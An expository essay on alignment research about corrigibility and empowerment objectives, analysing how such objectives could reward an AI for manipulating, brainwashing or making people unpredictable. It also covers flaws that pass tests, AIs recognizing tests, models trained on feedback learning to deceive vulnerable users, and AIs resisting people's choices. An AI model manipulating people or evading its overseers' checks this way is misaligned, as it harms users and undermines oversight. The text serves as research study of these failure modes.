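Gillen lists flaws that could go undetected in every early test. For instance, an AI might behave well because it imagines how an overseer would react, but do this only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does. That is nearly always the case while the AI is weak. Once the AI knows more than any person, the imagined overseer no longer affects its behavior.

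Developers could take the AI through these changes slowly and look for problems at every step. Gillen replies that by then the AI may be able to recognize a test. Developers could also read the AI's written reasoning, but a flaw may not appear there until a situation triggers it.

A commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice a problem as it emerged and report it while it still wanted to. Gillen accepted that this could happen when a change is gradual, but expected many changes to be sudden, as when someone realizes they no longer endorse a habit. Another commenter pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages over a long period. Gillen agreed that the analogy was decent and that overseers might sometimes catch such a process partway.

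These exchanges leave room for a less pessimistic view than Gillen's estimate that the iterative approach is almost certain to fail. Gillen bases that estimate on imagining flaws in hypothetical designs, a method he acknowledges could exaggerate the risk. The narrower claim that passing tests is weak evidence about behavior under very different conditions has much better support.

A reviewer of Harms's essays argued that the feedback problem is a criticism of current training methods rather than of CAST. The problem does apply to any training target, but much of CAST's advantage over training an AI on human values was that developers could recover from a near miss, which requires finding the flaw. Harms thinks a good theory of how minds work could maintain the feedback by helping engineers know what to look for, as a theory of engines helps a mechanic know to check the exhaust.

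### What Harms still defends

Harms still supports corrigibility as the sole target, and MIRI's profile of him describes CAST as his primary research focus. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he repeats that corrigibility is simpler than the whole of morality and that a purely corrigible AI should have no reason to scheme. He still hopes that imperfectly corrigible AIs will help their principals find their flaws. That hope depends on the AI being able to recognize its flaws and still wanting to report them, not on the image of a basin.

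The fund plans to award at least $200,000 in 2026, and critics of corrigibility are eligible. One commenter on the announcement argued that publishing a solution would do more harm than good, because nobody knows how to keep the people in charge of a corrigible superintelligence from abusing it. Harms replied with an admittedly rough sketch in which the principal is a council of 14 people. The AI would accept a correction only if all 14 agreed, but any one of them could shut it down.

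According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026), Harms chose eight of more than 100 applications, for a total of $132,000. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu received $20,000 for an eight-week attempt at a new formal definition based on things researchers can observe, such as written instructions and records of corrections. They plan to prove that the definition implies properties such as willingness to shut down, and to check the proofs with the program Lean. Harms is unsure whether they will make progress. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether an AI could satisfy the definition in some disastrous way, as it could with the 2024 formula.

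Two other grants pay for attempts to train language models with corrigibility as their only goal, which hardly anyone had tried. Ian Kahn, who received $35,000, is also building a benchmark that places models in realistic simulated tasks and uses another model to grade their behaviour against handwritten criteria. Ben Saudek received $3,000 to train an open model and test which related ideas it fails to distinguish from corrigibility. The fund does not require results before 2027.

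## Why the assistant may gain by changing what the person wants

Harms's score for an AI's policy includes a factor that penalizes changes to the principal's values. He added this factor because the rest of the formula gives an AI no reason to leave those values alone. Other measures of power don't give it a reason either, and under some of them an assistant can raise its score by changing the person it serves.

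| Change in the person | Effect on the score | Measures affected |
|---|---|---|
| New goals replace their old ones | None, so the change is free | Channel capacity, goal-attainment power, Harms's measure of the principal's power |
| Their behaviour becomes less predictable | Rises | Effective empowerment, and the entropy measures of Franzmeyer and colleagues |
| Their values become more random | Rises | Versions of Harms's measure that draw values from the person's real distribution |
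| They stop wanting to spend what they have | Rises over a long horizon | Channel capacity above all, and other measures that count unused options |

### Goals that make no difference to the score

The panel with four buttons gives a person 2 bits of empowerment whichever room they want to enter. If an assistant persuaded someone who loved the library to prefer the gym, the person's empowerment would still be 2 bits. Their goal-attainment power would not change either, because that measure gives no extra weight to the goal the person actually holds.

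Harms's measure averages over a fixed distribution of values, so an AI's score doesn't depend on which values the principal has. The AI gains nothing directly from brainwashing the principal, but it loses nothing either. Harms wrote that the AI would completely reshape the principal's values if doing so would increase the principal's power.

In the menu example, a course of conditioning that raised the person's β from 2 to 3 would increase their chance of picking the right one of six options from 60% to 80%, and their goal-attainment power from 1.09 to 1.94 bits. The score doesn't depend on whether the course preserves their love of music or replaces it with a love of efficiency, so the assistant would choose whichever course raised the score more.

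The robot that Heitzig and Potham describe forms no beliefs about what people actually want, so it cannot plan to change their goals, although it might change them by accident. An assistant that talks with people every day would probably learn a great deal about what they want, and would not have this useful limitation unless its designers imposed it.

### Rewards for unpredictable behaviour

Effective empowerment does depend on what the person wants, because it depends on what they do. On a panel where each button opens a different room, the action determines the state and the state reveals the action, so

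I(A; S) = H(S) = H(A)

The score is the uncertainty about which button the person will press, so an assistant could raise it from 0.63 to 2 bits by getting someone with a favourite button to press at random.

Making the person care less would work almost as well, because a strong preference lowers the assistant's score. Under the model of mistakes in the proof by Myers and colleagues, if the assistant persuaded the person to care a tenth as much about the difference between their favourite room and the others, they would press the favourite button 32% of the time and the assistant would score 1.98 bits.

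This follows from the definition and is not something researchers have observed. How far it applies to the published objectives varies. It applies most directly to a reward that Franzmeyer and colleagues call immediate choice. They wanted a cheaper substitute for counting the states a leader could reach, so they looked only one step ahead and assumed that every action leads to a different state. The reward then reduces to

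IC = H(π_L(a | s))

where π_L is the leader's policy. This is the uncertainty about the leader's next action and nothing else.

Immediate choice worked well as the assistants' reward in the foraging and tag games, and it was higher when the leader did better. In the foraging game, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of the maximum with a cooperative partner, and the leader earned 94.3% of the available reward. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 19.1% and 4.0%. But Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the leader first and then froze its policy. The assistant could steer the leader into situations where it already behaved less predictably, such as one with several apples to choose from, but could not make it care less about apples. If the leader had kept learning, the assistant would have had a reason to teach it to care less about them.

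The derivation also applies to the objective of Myers and colleagues, because they calculate it from the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. But their objective depends on later states, and a random press that leaves no trace carries no information about those states. Under the assumptions of their proof, including that early events eventually stop mattering, effective empowerment is at most (β/e)², which falls to zero as behaviour becomes random. Randomness raises the score when choices have lasting effects, for example when an opened door stays open. Over longer horizons, a person would probably score highest by repeatedly taking up unexpected projects and staying with each one long enough to change something.

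The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained cannot exploit this, because it only imitates finished text. An assistant trained in live conversations to increase uncertainty about a person's next words could do so by making the person harder to predict.

The problem also affects the use of effective empowerment to monitor people's situations. Yang and colleagues treat a fall in it as a sign that a person has lost agency, but it can also fall when someone has only found out what they like. If a person tries all four rooms equally often for a month and then settles on a favourite, their effective empowerment could fall from 2 bits to 0.63.

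### Scores based on the person's real values

A designer might try to make the measure account for what the person really wants. This can give an assistant a reason to change the person's goals, which would otherwise not have mattered to it.

Harms considered a version of his measure that draws both sets of values from the principal's real distribution, meaning the probabilities that the principal holds each of the possible value systems. In the earlier example of three value systems, an obedient AI would then score

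1 − Σ p²

where p is the probability of each system and Σ p² is the chance that two independent draws match. If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, the score is 0.185. If the AI scrambles the principal's values until all three systems are equally likely, the score rises to 0.667. A principal who is certain to hold one system scores zero, however obedient the AI is. Harms removed this incentive by fixing the distribution in advance, but then the score no longer depends on the values the principal really has.

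The compromise that Heitzig and Potham mention, in which the assistant weights goals by what it learns about the person, has a similar flaw. The assistant can gain by making people want what is easy to get. Suppose someone is equally likely to want to learn the violin, which they would manage 30% of the time, and to finish a television series, which they would manage 90% of the time. With ζ = 2, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.45. If the assistant persuades them until the odds are nine to one that they want to finish the series, the sum rises to 0.74 and their measured power rises by about 0.7 bits, although they can't do anything they couldn't do before.

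### People who save and never spend

People use up power when they get what they want, which gives an assistant another reason to change them over a long horizon. Cannell partly accepts this in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He expects an empowering AI to influence people with "clever words" at first and eventually to change some aspects of their minds, and argues that such changes would probably serve their long-term interests.

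In a comment on the essay, Charlie Steiner objected that an AI maximizing someone's empowerment would oppose their using it up. It would therefore prefer to persuade or rewrite them until they wanted power for its own sake, so a decent person and a sadist would end up with the same goal. Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. Some of it collects in a nearby pond, but a great many rivers reach the same ocean, where their waters are indistinguishable.

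Cannell replied that empowering someone now is the best way to serve their long-term goals, whatever those are, so the AI has no reason to change those goals. Cannell added that the AI would have to preserve the person's identity, since otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. Steiner answered that this requirement would only constrain the AI's search, and that the AI would still look for the most powerful being that passed its test for being the same person.

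Cannell then conceded that the AI might have an incentive to change a person's discount rate to match its own, but thought this would be a small change. It could be a large one, because a discount rate determines how much someone cares about this evening compared with the distant future. A person who gives the present almost no extra weight will put off every dinner and holiday for as long as the money could earn more.

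Steven Byrnes, another commenter, asked how the formula would distinguish two plans. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and on Tuesday hands them to the person to use for the rest of their life. In the other, the AI spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday onward the person gathers more resources themselves. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than any human could create wealth more effectively than a brainwashed human.

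This is a reasonable answer about earning, but Steiner's objection is about spending. Suppose the AI earns 10 units of money a day for someone who spends 4 of them on things they enjoy. After 30 days they have 180 units, but they would have 300 if the AI persuaded them to enjoy nothing that costs money. A more capable AI has the same incentive, because it gives the person more to spend.

Byrnes developed the argument in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. Byrnes distinguishes power from what people want it for, such as beauty, friendship and fun. An AI that maximized people's power would have reason to keep them from trading it for these things, or even wanting to. For example, if automated contracts coordinated people better than trust does, the AI might set up the contracts and remove people's feelings of trust and friendship. Cannell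 had written that the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to drift anyway. Byrnes replied that those values also determine whether the future is worth having.

Cannell suggested giving the AI a deadline. If its only aim was to maximize human empowerment in 2048, how people spent their power in 2049 would not affect its objective. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid that specific problem, but the AI would still have a reason to discourage people from spending their power before 2048, and no reason to protect what they wanted to do afterwards. Cannell then proposed extending the deadline into a continuous schedule, with a discount rate and short-term preferences learned from people. The schedule needs these learned parts because without them there is always a later moment to save power for and, as Byrnes observed, the time for people to use it never arrives.

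Steiner and Byrnes have the stronger case against maximizing empowerment alone. Cannell relies on learned preferences and on a conservative model of humanity that would stop the AI from changing people too much. Both may be good ideas, but they are additions to empowerment and do not follow from it.

Goal-attainment power handles saving somewhat better, because it falls if the assistant plans to block the person's purchases. But it does not fall if the assistant talks the person out of wanting to buy anything and would still permit any purchase, because every goal remains attainable even though the person pursues none of them.

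### Experiments on influence

Researchers have shown that training can produce manipulation nobody asked for, though the objective was not empowerment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Ellis and colleagues cite this work when they present empowerment as an alternative to training on human feedback. Because the experiment rewarded approval and used simulated users, it does not show how such training would change real people's goals.

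*Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and provides a reward for training assistants. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could disempower the user, for example because the user wanted an assistant to validate a claim or tell them what to do. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to elicit such a reply. The preference model sometimes favoured a potentially disempowering reply over one without that potential. Real users also sometimes rated potentially disempowering conversations favourably. The researchers suggest making empowerment an explicit part of preference models. Using effective empowerment for this could add an incentive to make people less predictable.

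*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is about how people's beliefs change when they talk with a language model that has a hidden agenda. The agenda is harmful in some conditions and benign in others, such as promoting the user's autonomy. The benign version resembles Cannell's AI that uses clever words to make people more powerful. But the researchers instructed the model to steer the user secretly, so the study can show how people respond to manipulation but not whether a model would learn to manipulate from its objective. The study is also about beliefs, which can change while a person's goals stay the same.

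No published experiment appears to have tested whether an assistant trained to increase empowerment changes what people want. In the experiments on such assistants, either the assistant's partner was a program or the researchers set the person's task, so a change in goals would have been hard to detect.

A short test could also miss the effect. Byrnes points out that an AI's motive to change people's values might not affect its behaviour until much later, for instance when it is uploading human minds to computers and can choose which desires to leave out.

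## Penalties for changing the person's values

If changing a person's values costs an AI nothing, one repair is to charge for it. Harms did this in his 2024 formula by multiplying two numbers:

score = (principal's power with the AI − principal's power under the null policy) × similarity

Similarity compares the values the principal is likely to have if the AI acts with those they would likely have under the null policy of doing nothing. It is 1 if the two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

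Suppose ordinary help adds 2.5 units to a person's power without changing their values. Adding a philosophy lesson raises the gain to 3 units because the person gets better at saying what they want, but it also changes some of what they care about. The AI could instead brainwash them into someone who gives perfectly clear orders.

| What the AI does | Power added | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
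| Ordinary help | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary help and a philosophy lesson | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Brainwashing | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The AI withholds the lesson and chooses the brainwashing. Harms recognized the first fault, calling the factor a bad choice because it discourages even a talk about the history of philosophy. He kept it only because it works in toy problems and he knew of nothing better. The second fault arises because the factor is multiplied by the person's power, so a large enough gain in power can outweigh the penalty for any change in values.

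One similarity function that Harms suggests shows how the price works. It is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / P₀(v))

P(v) is the probability that the principal ends up with values v if the AI acts, and P₀(v) is the same probability under the null policy. If the AI makes someone certain to hold values that they would otherwise have held with probability p, the similarity equals p. The brainwashing in the table therefore matches a case where a person was equally likely to end up devoted to music or to business, and the AI makes it certain that they end up devoted to business. The lesson matches a case where the person's chance of choosing music rises from 50% to about 82%.

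With these numbers, brainwashing that adds 10 units scores higher than ordinary help whenever the new values had more than a 25% chance of arising anyway. The factor strongly protects people against values that are foreign to them, but it protects them much less when they are undecided, which is when people are easiest to push.

The penalty also compares only the probabilities of different values, so it can miss changes to an individual's values. Suppose an undecided person is equally likely to go into music or business, and the AI can tell which way they are leaning and always reverses it. The odds are still even, so the similarity is 1 and the AI receives no penalty, although it has changed the person's values in every case.

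Multiplying the change in power by the similarity of the person's values before and after also creates a bad incentive when the AI reduces someone's power. A policy that reduces the person's power by 10 units scores −10 if their values stay the same, but only −5 if the similarity is 0.5, so changing their values halves the penalty. A full maximizer would avoid both policies, since doing nothing scores zero. A soft maximizer sometimes takes bad actions, and it would prefer the one that also changes the person's values.

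### What would have happened anyway

The null policy is a poor baseline when other people are trying to change the principal's values. A commenter on Harms's essay objected that the AI could not defend its principal against them, possibly even if the principal asked it to.

Suppose a propagandist has a 90% chance of converting the person if the AI does nothing. If the AI blocks the propaganda, the person is certain to keep their current values. Under the null policy they had only a 10% chance of keeping them, so the similarity is 0.1. If blocking the propaganda gives the person 20 units of power, multiplying by the similarity reduces the score to 2, which is less than the AI would score for ordinary help that leaves the propagandist alone.

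Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse than the commenter had described. The AI could not even let the principal use a general tool, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. If something else stopped the propagandist, the AI might do the manipulating itself to match the baseline. Harms had already described a similar problem in the original essay. An AI that did nothing would be useless, so its owners would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have gradually changed their values, the real AI has a reason to change them in the same way.

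He proposes comparing values over a single time step, as if each minute the AI had a one in 10³⁰ chance of freezing until the next. The baseline is then what the principal would value if the AI froze now, which is very nearly what they value already. An AI judged this way could build the fortress on request. The principal's values might end up far from what they would have been if the AI had never acted, but no single minute would account for much of the difference.

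This penalty is weak against slow manipulation. Moving someone from 50% to 82% in one jump has a similarity of 0.80. If the AI moves them one percentage point at a time, each of the 32 steps has a similarity above 0.999, and multiplying them together gives about 0.99. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so halving the step size roughly halves the total penalty, and an AI that takes small enough steps incurs almost no penalty. Harms suggested that a smaller penalty for manipulating earlier and later versions of the principal might help, but didn't work out the details.

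### Allowing the changes people welcome

A penalty on all change is too broad if it covers changes of plan. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argued that Harms had understated how bad his stopgap penalty was, because even true facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the penalty covers only terminal values, the things someone wants for their own sake. An AI may tell a person that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there. It should not tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much they care about pigs, unless it has to counteract someone else's pressure on them.

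Harms distinguishes beliefs from values by their roles in planning. One part of the mind models the world and can be right or wrong, and another judges how desirable each outcome would be. When an accident closed the road on his drive home, he corrected his model and took a detour, but he wanted to get home as much as before. Byrnes accepted that the original criticism might have been overstated.

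The distinction resolves the shop example but helps less with the pigs, because stories about their suffering may be entirely true, and many people would want to hear them before deciding what to eat. Harms acknowledges this, saying he worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. His penalty would block that AI, but it would also block one that offered the same facts as part of an honest education.

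A more flexible version would assign each instruction an influence budget, the amount of value change that the principal approves by giving the instruction. If a request for a philosophy lesson allowed any similarity down to 0.8 without penalty, the lesson in the table would score 3 and beat ordinary help. Harms finds the idea promising but describes a way to abuse it. A propagandist might offer resources to any AI that gives its principal certain values, and the AI could use the budget to make that change and collect the resources. The budget limits how far the person's values move but not in which direction. A lesson that raises the chance of a life in music from 50% to 82% uses as much of the budget as one that lowers it to 18%.

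Judging the direction of a change in values requires a standard for where the person should end up. Byrnes considers using the conclusions an idealized copy of the person would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under this standard, an AI is giving counsel if it moves the person toward those conclusions and manipulating if it moves them away. This standard would permit both the philosophy lesson and the defence against propaganda.

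It also raises several questions, most of which Byrnes lists but doesn't try to settle. The copy might go mad given infinite time. Some people might never reach true beliefs through reflection. An AI that was confident about the copy's conclusions might ignore corrections from the living person, just as Queen Alice's mind-reading servants ignored her orders. The standard also doesn't restrict the method, so brainwashing someone into the right conclusion would count as counsel. And the AI would have to predict what the person would want after ideal reflection, which is harder than guessing what they want now.

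One commenter described a way to use many imperfect judges instead of one ideal judge, based on an appendix by the research group ARC Theory. The AI considers every action it could take and the future self the person would become after each, and it acts only if those selves collectively approve. Suppose one of its ten possible actions is to show the person an advertisement so persuasive that they will want the world filled with paperclips. The self who saw the advertisement approves, but the other nine, who can ask an honest AI what that world is like, do not, so the AI doesn't show it. Asking all ten matters because a person who had been successfully brainwashed would be glad of it.

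However, the verdict depends on how the designer counts actions. If nine of the ten were slightly different paperclip advertisements, the vote would go the other way. In the commenter's subtler example, a single experience would shift a person one unit toward caring about cats rather than dogs, and nothing would shift them back. If the designer weights futures with and without the experience equally, the person ends up half a unit closer to cats. If the experience is strange and takes a lot of arranging, it might deserve less weight, and the shift would be smaller. The commenter expects the method to give terrible results with extremely intelligent AIs if only future humans judge, and relies on people handing the judging to a trustworthy AI before AIs become that intelligent.

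### An AI with no stake in what people want

Another approach removes the AI's incentive to change the person's values instead of penalizing the change. The designer scores each plan as if those values will develop as they would have without the AI's influence. This kind of objective is path-specific, meaning that it ignores any gain in score that comes from the AI's effect on the person's values.

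In the earlier example, the AI earns 10 units of money each day and the person spends 4 of them. A path-specific score subtracts those 4 units even if the AI persuades the person not to spend them, so the AI scores 180 after 30 days either way.

But removing the AI's motive to change someone doesn't give it a motive to avoid changing them. Suppose another plan yields 11 units a day and, as a side effect, makes the person lose their love of music. This plan scores (11 − 4) × 30 = 210, so the AI chooses it. Utility indifference had the same weakness, since it gave the AI no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. The designer also still has to specify how the person's values would have developed without the AI, so the baseline problem returns.

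Byrnes thinks indifference matches most people's intuitions well, since information seems fair if nobody selected it to produce a particular desire. The objection is that indifference would make an AI bad at explaining things. Byrnes wants advanced AI to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people who may find them strange. To do that, the AI has to notice where someone is confused and look for a better way to put the point. It is then optimizing what that person will believe, which affects what they desire.

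A commenter replied that the AI could aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for them to accept the conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to persuade them further. This seems the most practical suggestion in the discussion, because a teacher can test whether a student understands an argument without asking whether they agree with it. The AI would still choose which arguments to explain, and that choice can change a person's mind even if every explanation is fair.

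Another commenter would allow influence only for particular purposes. An AI helping a company write the document that governs its models' behaviour could explain the relevant considerations, but it should ignore the later effects of people believing them. If it feared that the default reading of a rule would lead to a bad document, it should leave a note saying so rather than frame the discussion to get the result it prefers. The commenter admits that this makes the AI less useful.

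Sincerity does not stop an AI from misleading people. Byrnes would like the AI to resemble a disagreeable nerd who badly wants people to understand. A reader pointed out that a well-meaning conspiracy theorist also fits this description and cannot tell that he is wrong. The reader suggested that the AI also consider whether the listener wants to hear about the subject and how high the stakes are.

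Some researchers hope that a general penalty on large side effects would cover manipulation, because changing a person's goals usually has large consequences. Byrnes answers that good advice has large consequences too. An impact penalty would punish an AI more for telling someone they have a treatable illness, which may lead them to rearrange their whole life, than for secretly steering them to a different brand of tea, which hardly affects the world.

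Attainable utility preservation is a related method that penalizes an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Byrnes dismisses it for treating agents as free to choose, as though their decisions had no causes. A more concrete problem, which goal-attainment power shares, is that it protects abilities rather than values. Even if a designer applied the penalty to the person's abilities instead of the AI's, it would be zero if the AI talked the person out of wanting any of the four rooms, because the person could still enter each of them.

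### Counsel, manipulation and the causes of desire

Each repair so far tries to separate good influence from bad, and Byrnes suspects that no definition can do this precisely enough for AI safety. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and that person presses it, observers trace the press back to Bob's will and say he manipulated the person. They stop at Bob because they intuitively treat a will as having no causes of its own, though every desire has causes, such as upbringing, hunger or the last conversation. As an AI gets better at predicting how each remark will change a person, it has less use for the idea that some of the resulting desires are really the person's own.

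Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. People skilled at changing minds usually think of themselves as inspiring rather than manipulative, which is why a book on the skill is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Byrnes expects that an AI with its own goal and a rule against manipulation would likewise regard each step as helpful advice while gradually shifting people's norms toward its goal.

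The free-will part of this argument is easier to answer. One commenter defined deception without mentioning free will. On this definition, A tells B something false or incomplete, and B predictably forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that serves A's preferences over B's own. Another pointed out that in control theory a system can aim at something by pushing an error signal toward zero, without any uncaused will. Byrnes agreed that a clear concept can overlap with a muddled one and said he discussed free will only to show that a definition might not exist. The main evidence is that every candidate definition fails. The definition of deception does not change this, because an AI can also change what someone cares about by telling them the whole truth in a well-chosen order.

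John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered an indirect reason to think that a definition does exist. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subgoal could take over the others, the system would never finish anything complicated. Any capable mind must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other, and people might be able to copy it. Byrnes replied that human minds do not have separate parts of this kind. Someone in a hurry to dry a wool sweater still remembers that they want to look nice tonight, so they don't put it in a hot dryer, which would shrink it. Wentworth answered that people lose sight of the larger goal all the time. He also conceded that his argument shows only that some solution should exist and gives little idea of what it is.

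Byrnes read Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* as suggesting that an AI would learn what it means not to be manipulated itself and then apply the idea to people. Byrnes doubted this because an AI with the goal of making paperclips resists changes to that goal only because they would lead to fewer paperclips, whereas people are still finding out what they want. Cannell denied claiming this and replied that being empowered is different from not being manipulated. Manipulating people could sometimes be the best way for an AI that maximizes human empowerment to increase their long-term potential. Cannell thinks any approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children. That may be true, but it means that an empowerment objective needs a separate rule against manipulation, which Cannell does not propose.

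Without a definition of manipulation, the AI could rely on the person's own judgement. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested telling an obedient AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. If the AI liked pink ponies, for example, it would have to admit that it had been describing futures in a way that made ponies attractive, and the user could tell it to stop. Another commenter doubted that the AI would ever admit this, because an AI that wanted ponies enough could steer the user away from asking, or arrange its behaviour so that an honest answer sounded harmless. The first commenter replied that an AI that truly wants to follow instructions would not look for ways around them. The protection therefore depends on how obedient the AI is.

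People's judgements also conflict over time. Harms describes a man who wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but does not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that acted on the wish might manipulate him overnight. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should ignore the wish and follow his instructions, even if his distrust is unjustified. Agreeing in advance doesn't resolve such conflicts either. One commenter noted that some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by the coach or therapist.

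Harms would now teach the distinction with examples instead of a formula. Developers would begin with a small set of familiar tasks, list as completely as they could what manipulation would look like in each, and train the AI to stay passive everywhere else. They would then gradually relax the passivity. The commenter who had raised the problem of defending the principal also worried that the examples might contain several different ideas of manipulation, leaving it to luck which one the AI learned.

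## When more options include dangerous or irreversible ones

An assistant can harm a person by giving them more options, even if it doesn't change their values. For example, adding a switch that burns down the house raises channel capacity, just as unlocking another room does.

### A fifth button

Suppose the assistant can add a fifth button to the panel with four buttons and four rooms. Pressing it ends all the person's future choices, for example by killing them. With this button, the person can bring about five distinguishable outcomes instead of four, so their one-step capacity rises from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

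The gain persists over a longer horizon, because capacity is a maximum and an extra option cannot lower it. If the measure counts whole histories, ten presses on the original panel give 4¹⁰ histories, or 20 bits. The fifth button adds every history in which the person stops early, which raises the capacity to about 20.4 bits.

A designer could instead recompute the one-step capacity at every moment and add up the results, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step into the future. The loss then becomes visible, because every moment after the press contributes zero. But the assistant now has to know the probability p that the person will press the fifth button at any given step. The totals are

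without the button: 2 / (1 − γ)

with the button: log₂ 5 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

and the assistant gains by handing it over whenever

p < ((log₂ 5 − 2) / 2) × (1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.16% per step, and with γ = 0.9 it is about 1.8%. If a step is a day, a person just under the limit has about a 45% chance of pressing the button within a year for γ = 0.99, and about a 42% chance of pressing it within a month for γ = 0.9. An assistant that assumes the person never errs and never wants to end everything sets p to zero and hands over the button whatever the value of γ.

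Heitzig and Potham worked through a similar case in 2025, using their measure of how many goals a person can attain. A robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma, which leaves staying alive as their only attainable goal. Their objective assigns a penalty to each moment, and the penalty shrinks as the person's power rises. It is 1/100 per moment for someone awake with 100 attainable goals and 1 for someone in a coma. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step.

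The table gives the highest per-step chance of use at which an assistant would still hand over this kind of option, with γ = 0.99.

| Options the person already has | Adding up capacity | Heitzig and Potham's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.067% |
| 100 | 0.0022% | 0.0001% |

Both rules are stricter for people who already have many options, since one more adds little and they have more to lose. Heitzig and Potham's rule is stricter still because it penalizes a helpless moment so heavily. Under it, a risky tool that doubled the person's attainable goals from 100 to 200 would still be worth providing at a risk of up to about 0.005% per step.

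Heitzig and Potham chose p directly in this example. Elsewhere in the paper, the robot treats the person's goal as a new random draw from the list at every step. If p followed from that rule and the coma were on the list, even someone who never errs would take the pill about once in every 101 steps, and the robot would always withhold it. The result therefore depends on how often the person errs and on the probability the model assigns to their wanting a coma.

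### Fences, drugs and the human model

Cannell responds to the problem of dangerous options by arguing that lasting harm is itself a loss of empowerment. According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an agent about to die has almost no empowerment. In an online discussion, a commenter objected that people accept many restrictions for safety, such as fences at the top of stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that hide the live wires. The commenter also supported limits on weapons and thought it would be terrible if an AI taught people a simple way to build a nuclear weapon in a garage.

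Cannell replied that these are all trade-offs between kinds of empowerment. A fence takes away the option of jumping down the stairs but prevents injuries that would take away far more options. Someone who gives up access to an addictive drug in advance can gain empowerment, because addiction is so disempowering. The sum for the fifth button supports this reply whenever p is high enough. The reply works less well for the nuclear weapon, which mostly threatens people other than its owner, so an AI would also have to count those people's power.

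The commenter answered that the reply depends on a model of human irrationality. A perfectly rational person would not fall down the stairs, so a fence would only remove one of their options. The commenter argued that modelling irrationality is an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of alignment. Cannell denied that the AI needs such a model. In his example, a child doesn't understand what the fence is for, and the AI should calculate the child's empowerment from its own, better model of the world, which predicts the fall.

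Cannell is right that the AI should use its own knowledge of stairs, but that knowledge covers only how harmful a fall would be. The chance of a fall depends on how the child behaves, so predicting falls means modeling the child's mistakes. The model doesn't have to be very deep, since an insurer can estimate how often people fall without any theory of rationality. The commenter's objection is stronger when the AI has to tell a mistake from a choice.

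Under an empowerment objective, an option someone gives up on purpose lowers the score as much as one they lose by accident. Commenters on Cannell's essay gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell accepted that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, but argued that many such cases trade one kind of empowerment for another. The submarine trip, for example, costs money but gives the tourists knowledge and a story to tell their friends.

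A harder case in the same discussion is someone who spends 500 years climbing mountains and skiing on the moons of Saturn, then decides to end their life. Cannell agreed that an AI maximizing only that person's empowerment would never favour that choice. Cannell later argued that any fully aligned AI would also prevent suicide, giving the example of Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Bob as he was before the tumour would want the AI to step in. This is a good reason to treat the tumour, but it does not settle the case of someone who is well and has long considered the decision. The commenter who raised the 500-year case replied that if people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want, the proposal needs corrigibility after all.

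Another commenter considered an AI that would normally increase the person's empowerment but would switch to helping with their actual goal once it detected that they meant to commit to something. The commenter doubted that this would work. The AI would also have to infer what the person wants just when a wrong guess would be hardest to undo.

### Asking before acting

Goal-attainment power does account for human mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham show that this gives a robot a reason to check its orders. In their 2026 model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot commits in advance to act once it gets k matching answers in a row, meaning one order and k − 1 confirmations. If any answer differs, it starts over. Each answer takes one step, and the person's capability is multiplied by 0.99 at each step.

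| Matching answers required | Robot eventually does what the person wanted | Capability, allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks for one confirmation. A third answer would prevent a few more mistakes, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit. The best number of answers depends on the error rate. Under the formula, the robot obeys at once when the rate is 1% and requires three matching answers when it is 30%. As the rate approaches 50%, the best number falls again, because the person so often fails to confirm an order they meant to give.

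These numbers depend on small details of the model. Using the same rates, Heitzig and Potham found in 2025 that the robot should require three matching answers, because that version did not count the time taken by the final, successful round. Both calculations assume that the robot's objective counts only the person's present power. If it also counted later power, delaying an irreversible action would have value in itself, so the robot would ask more often.

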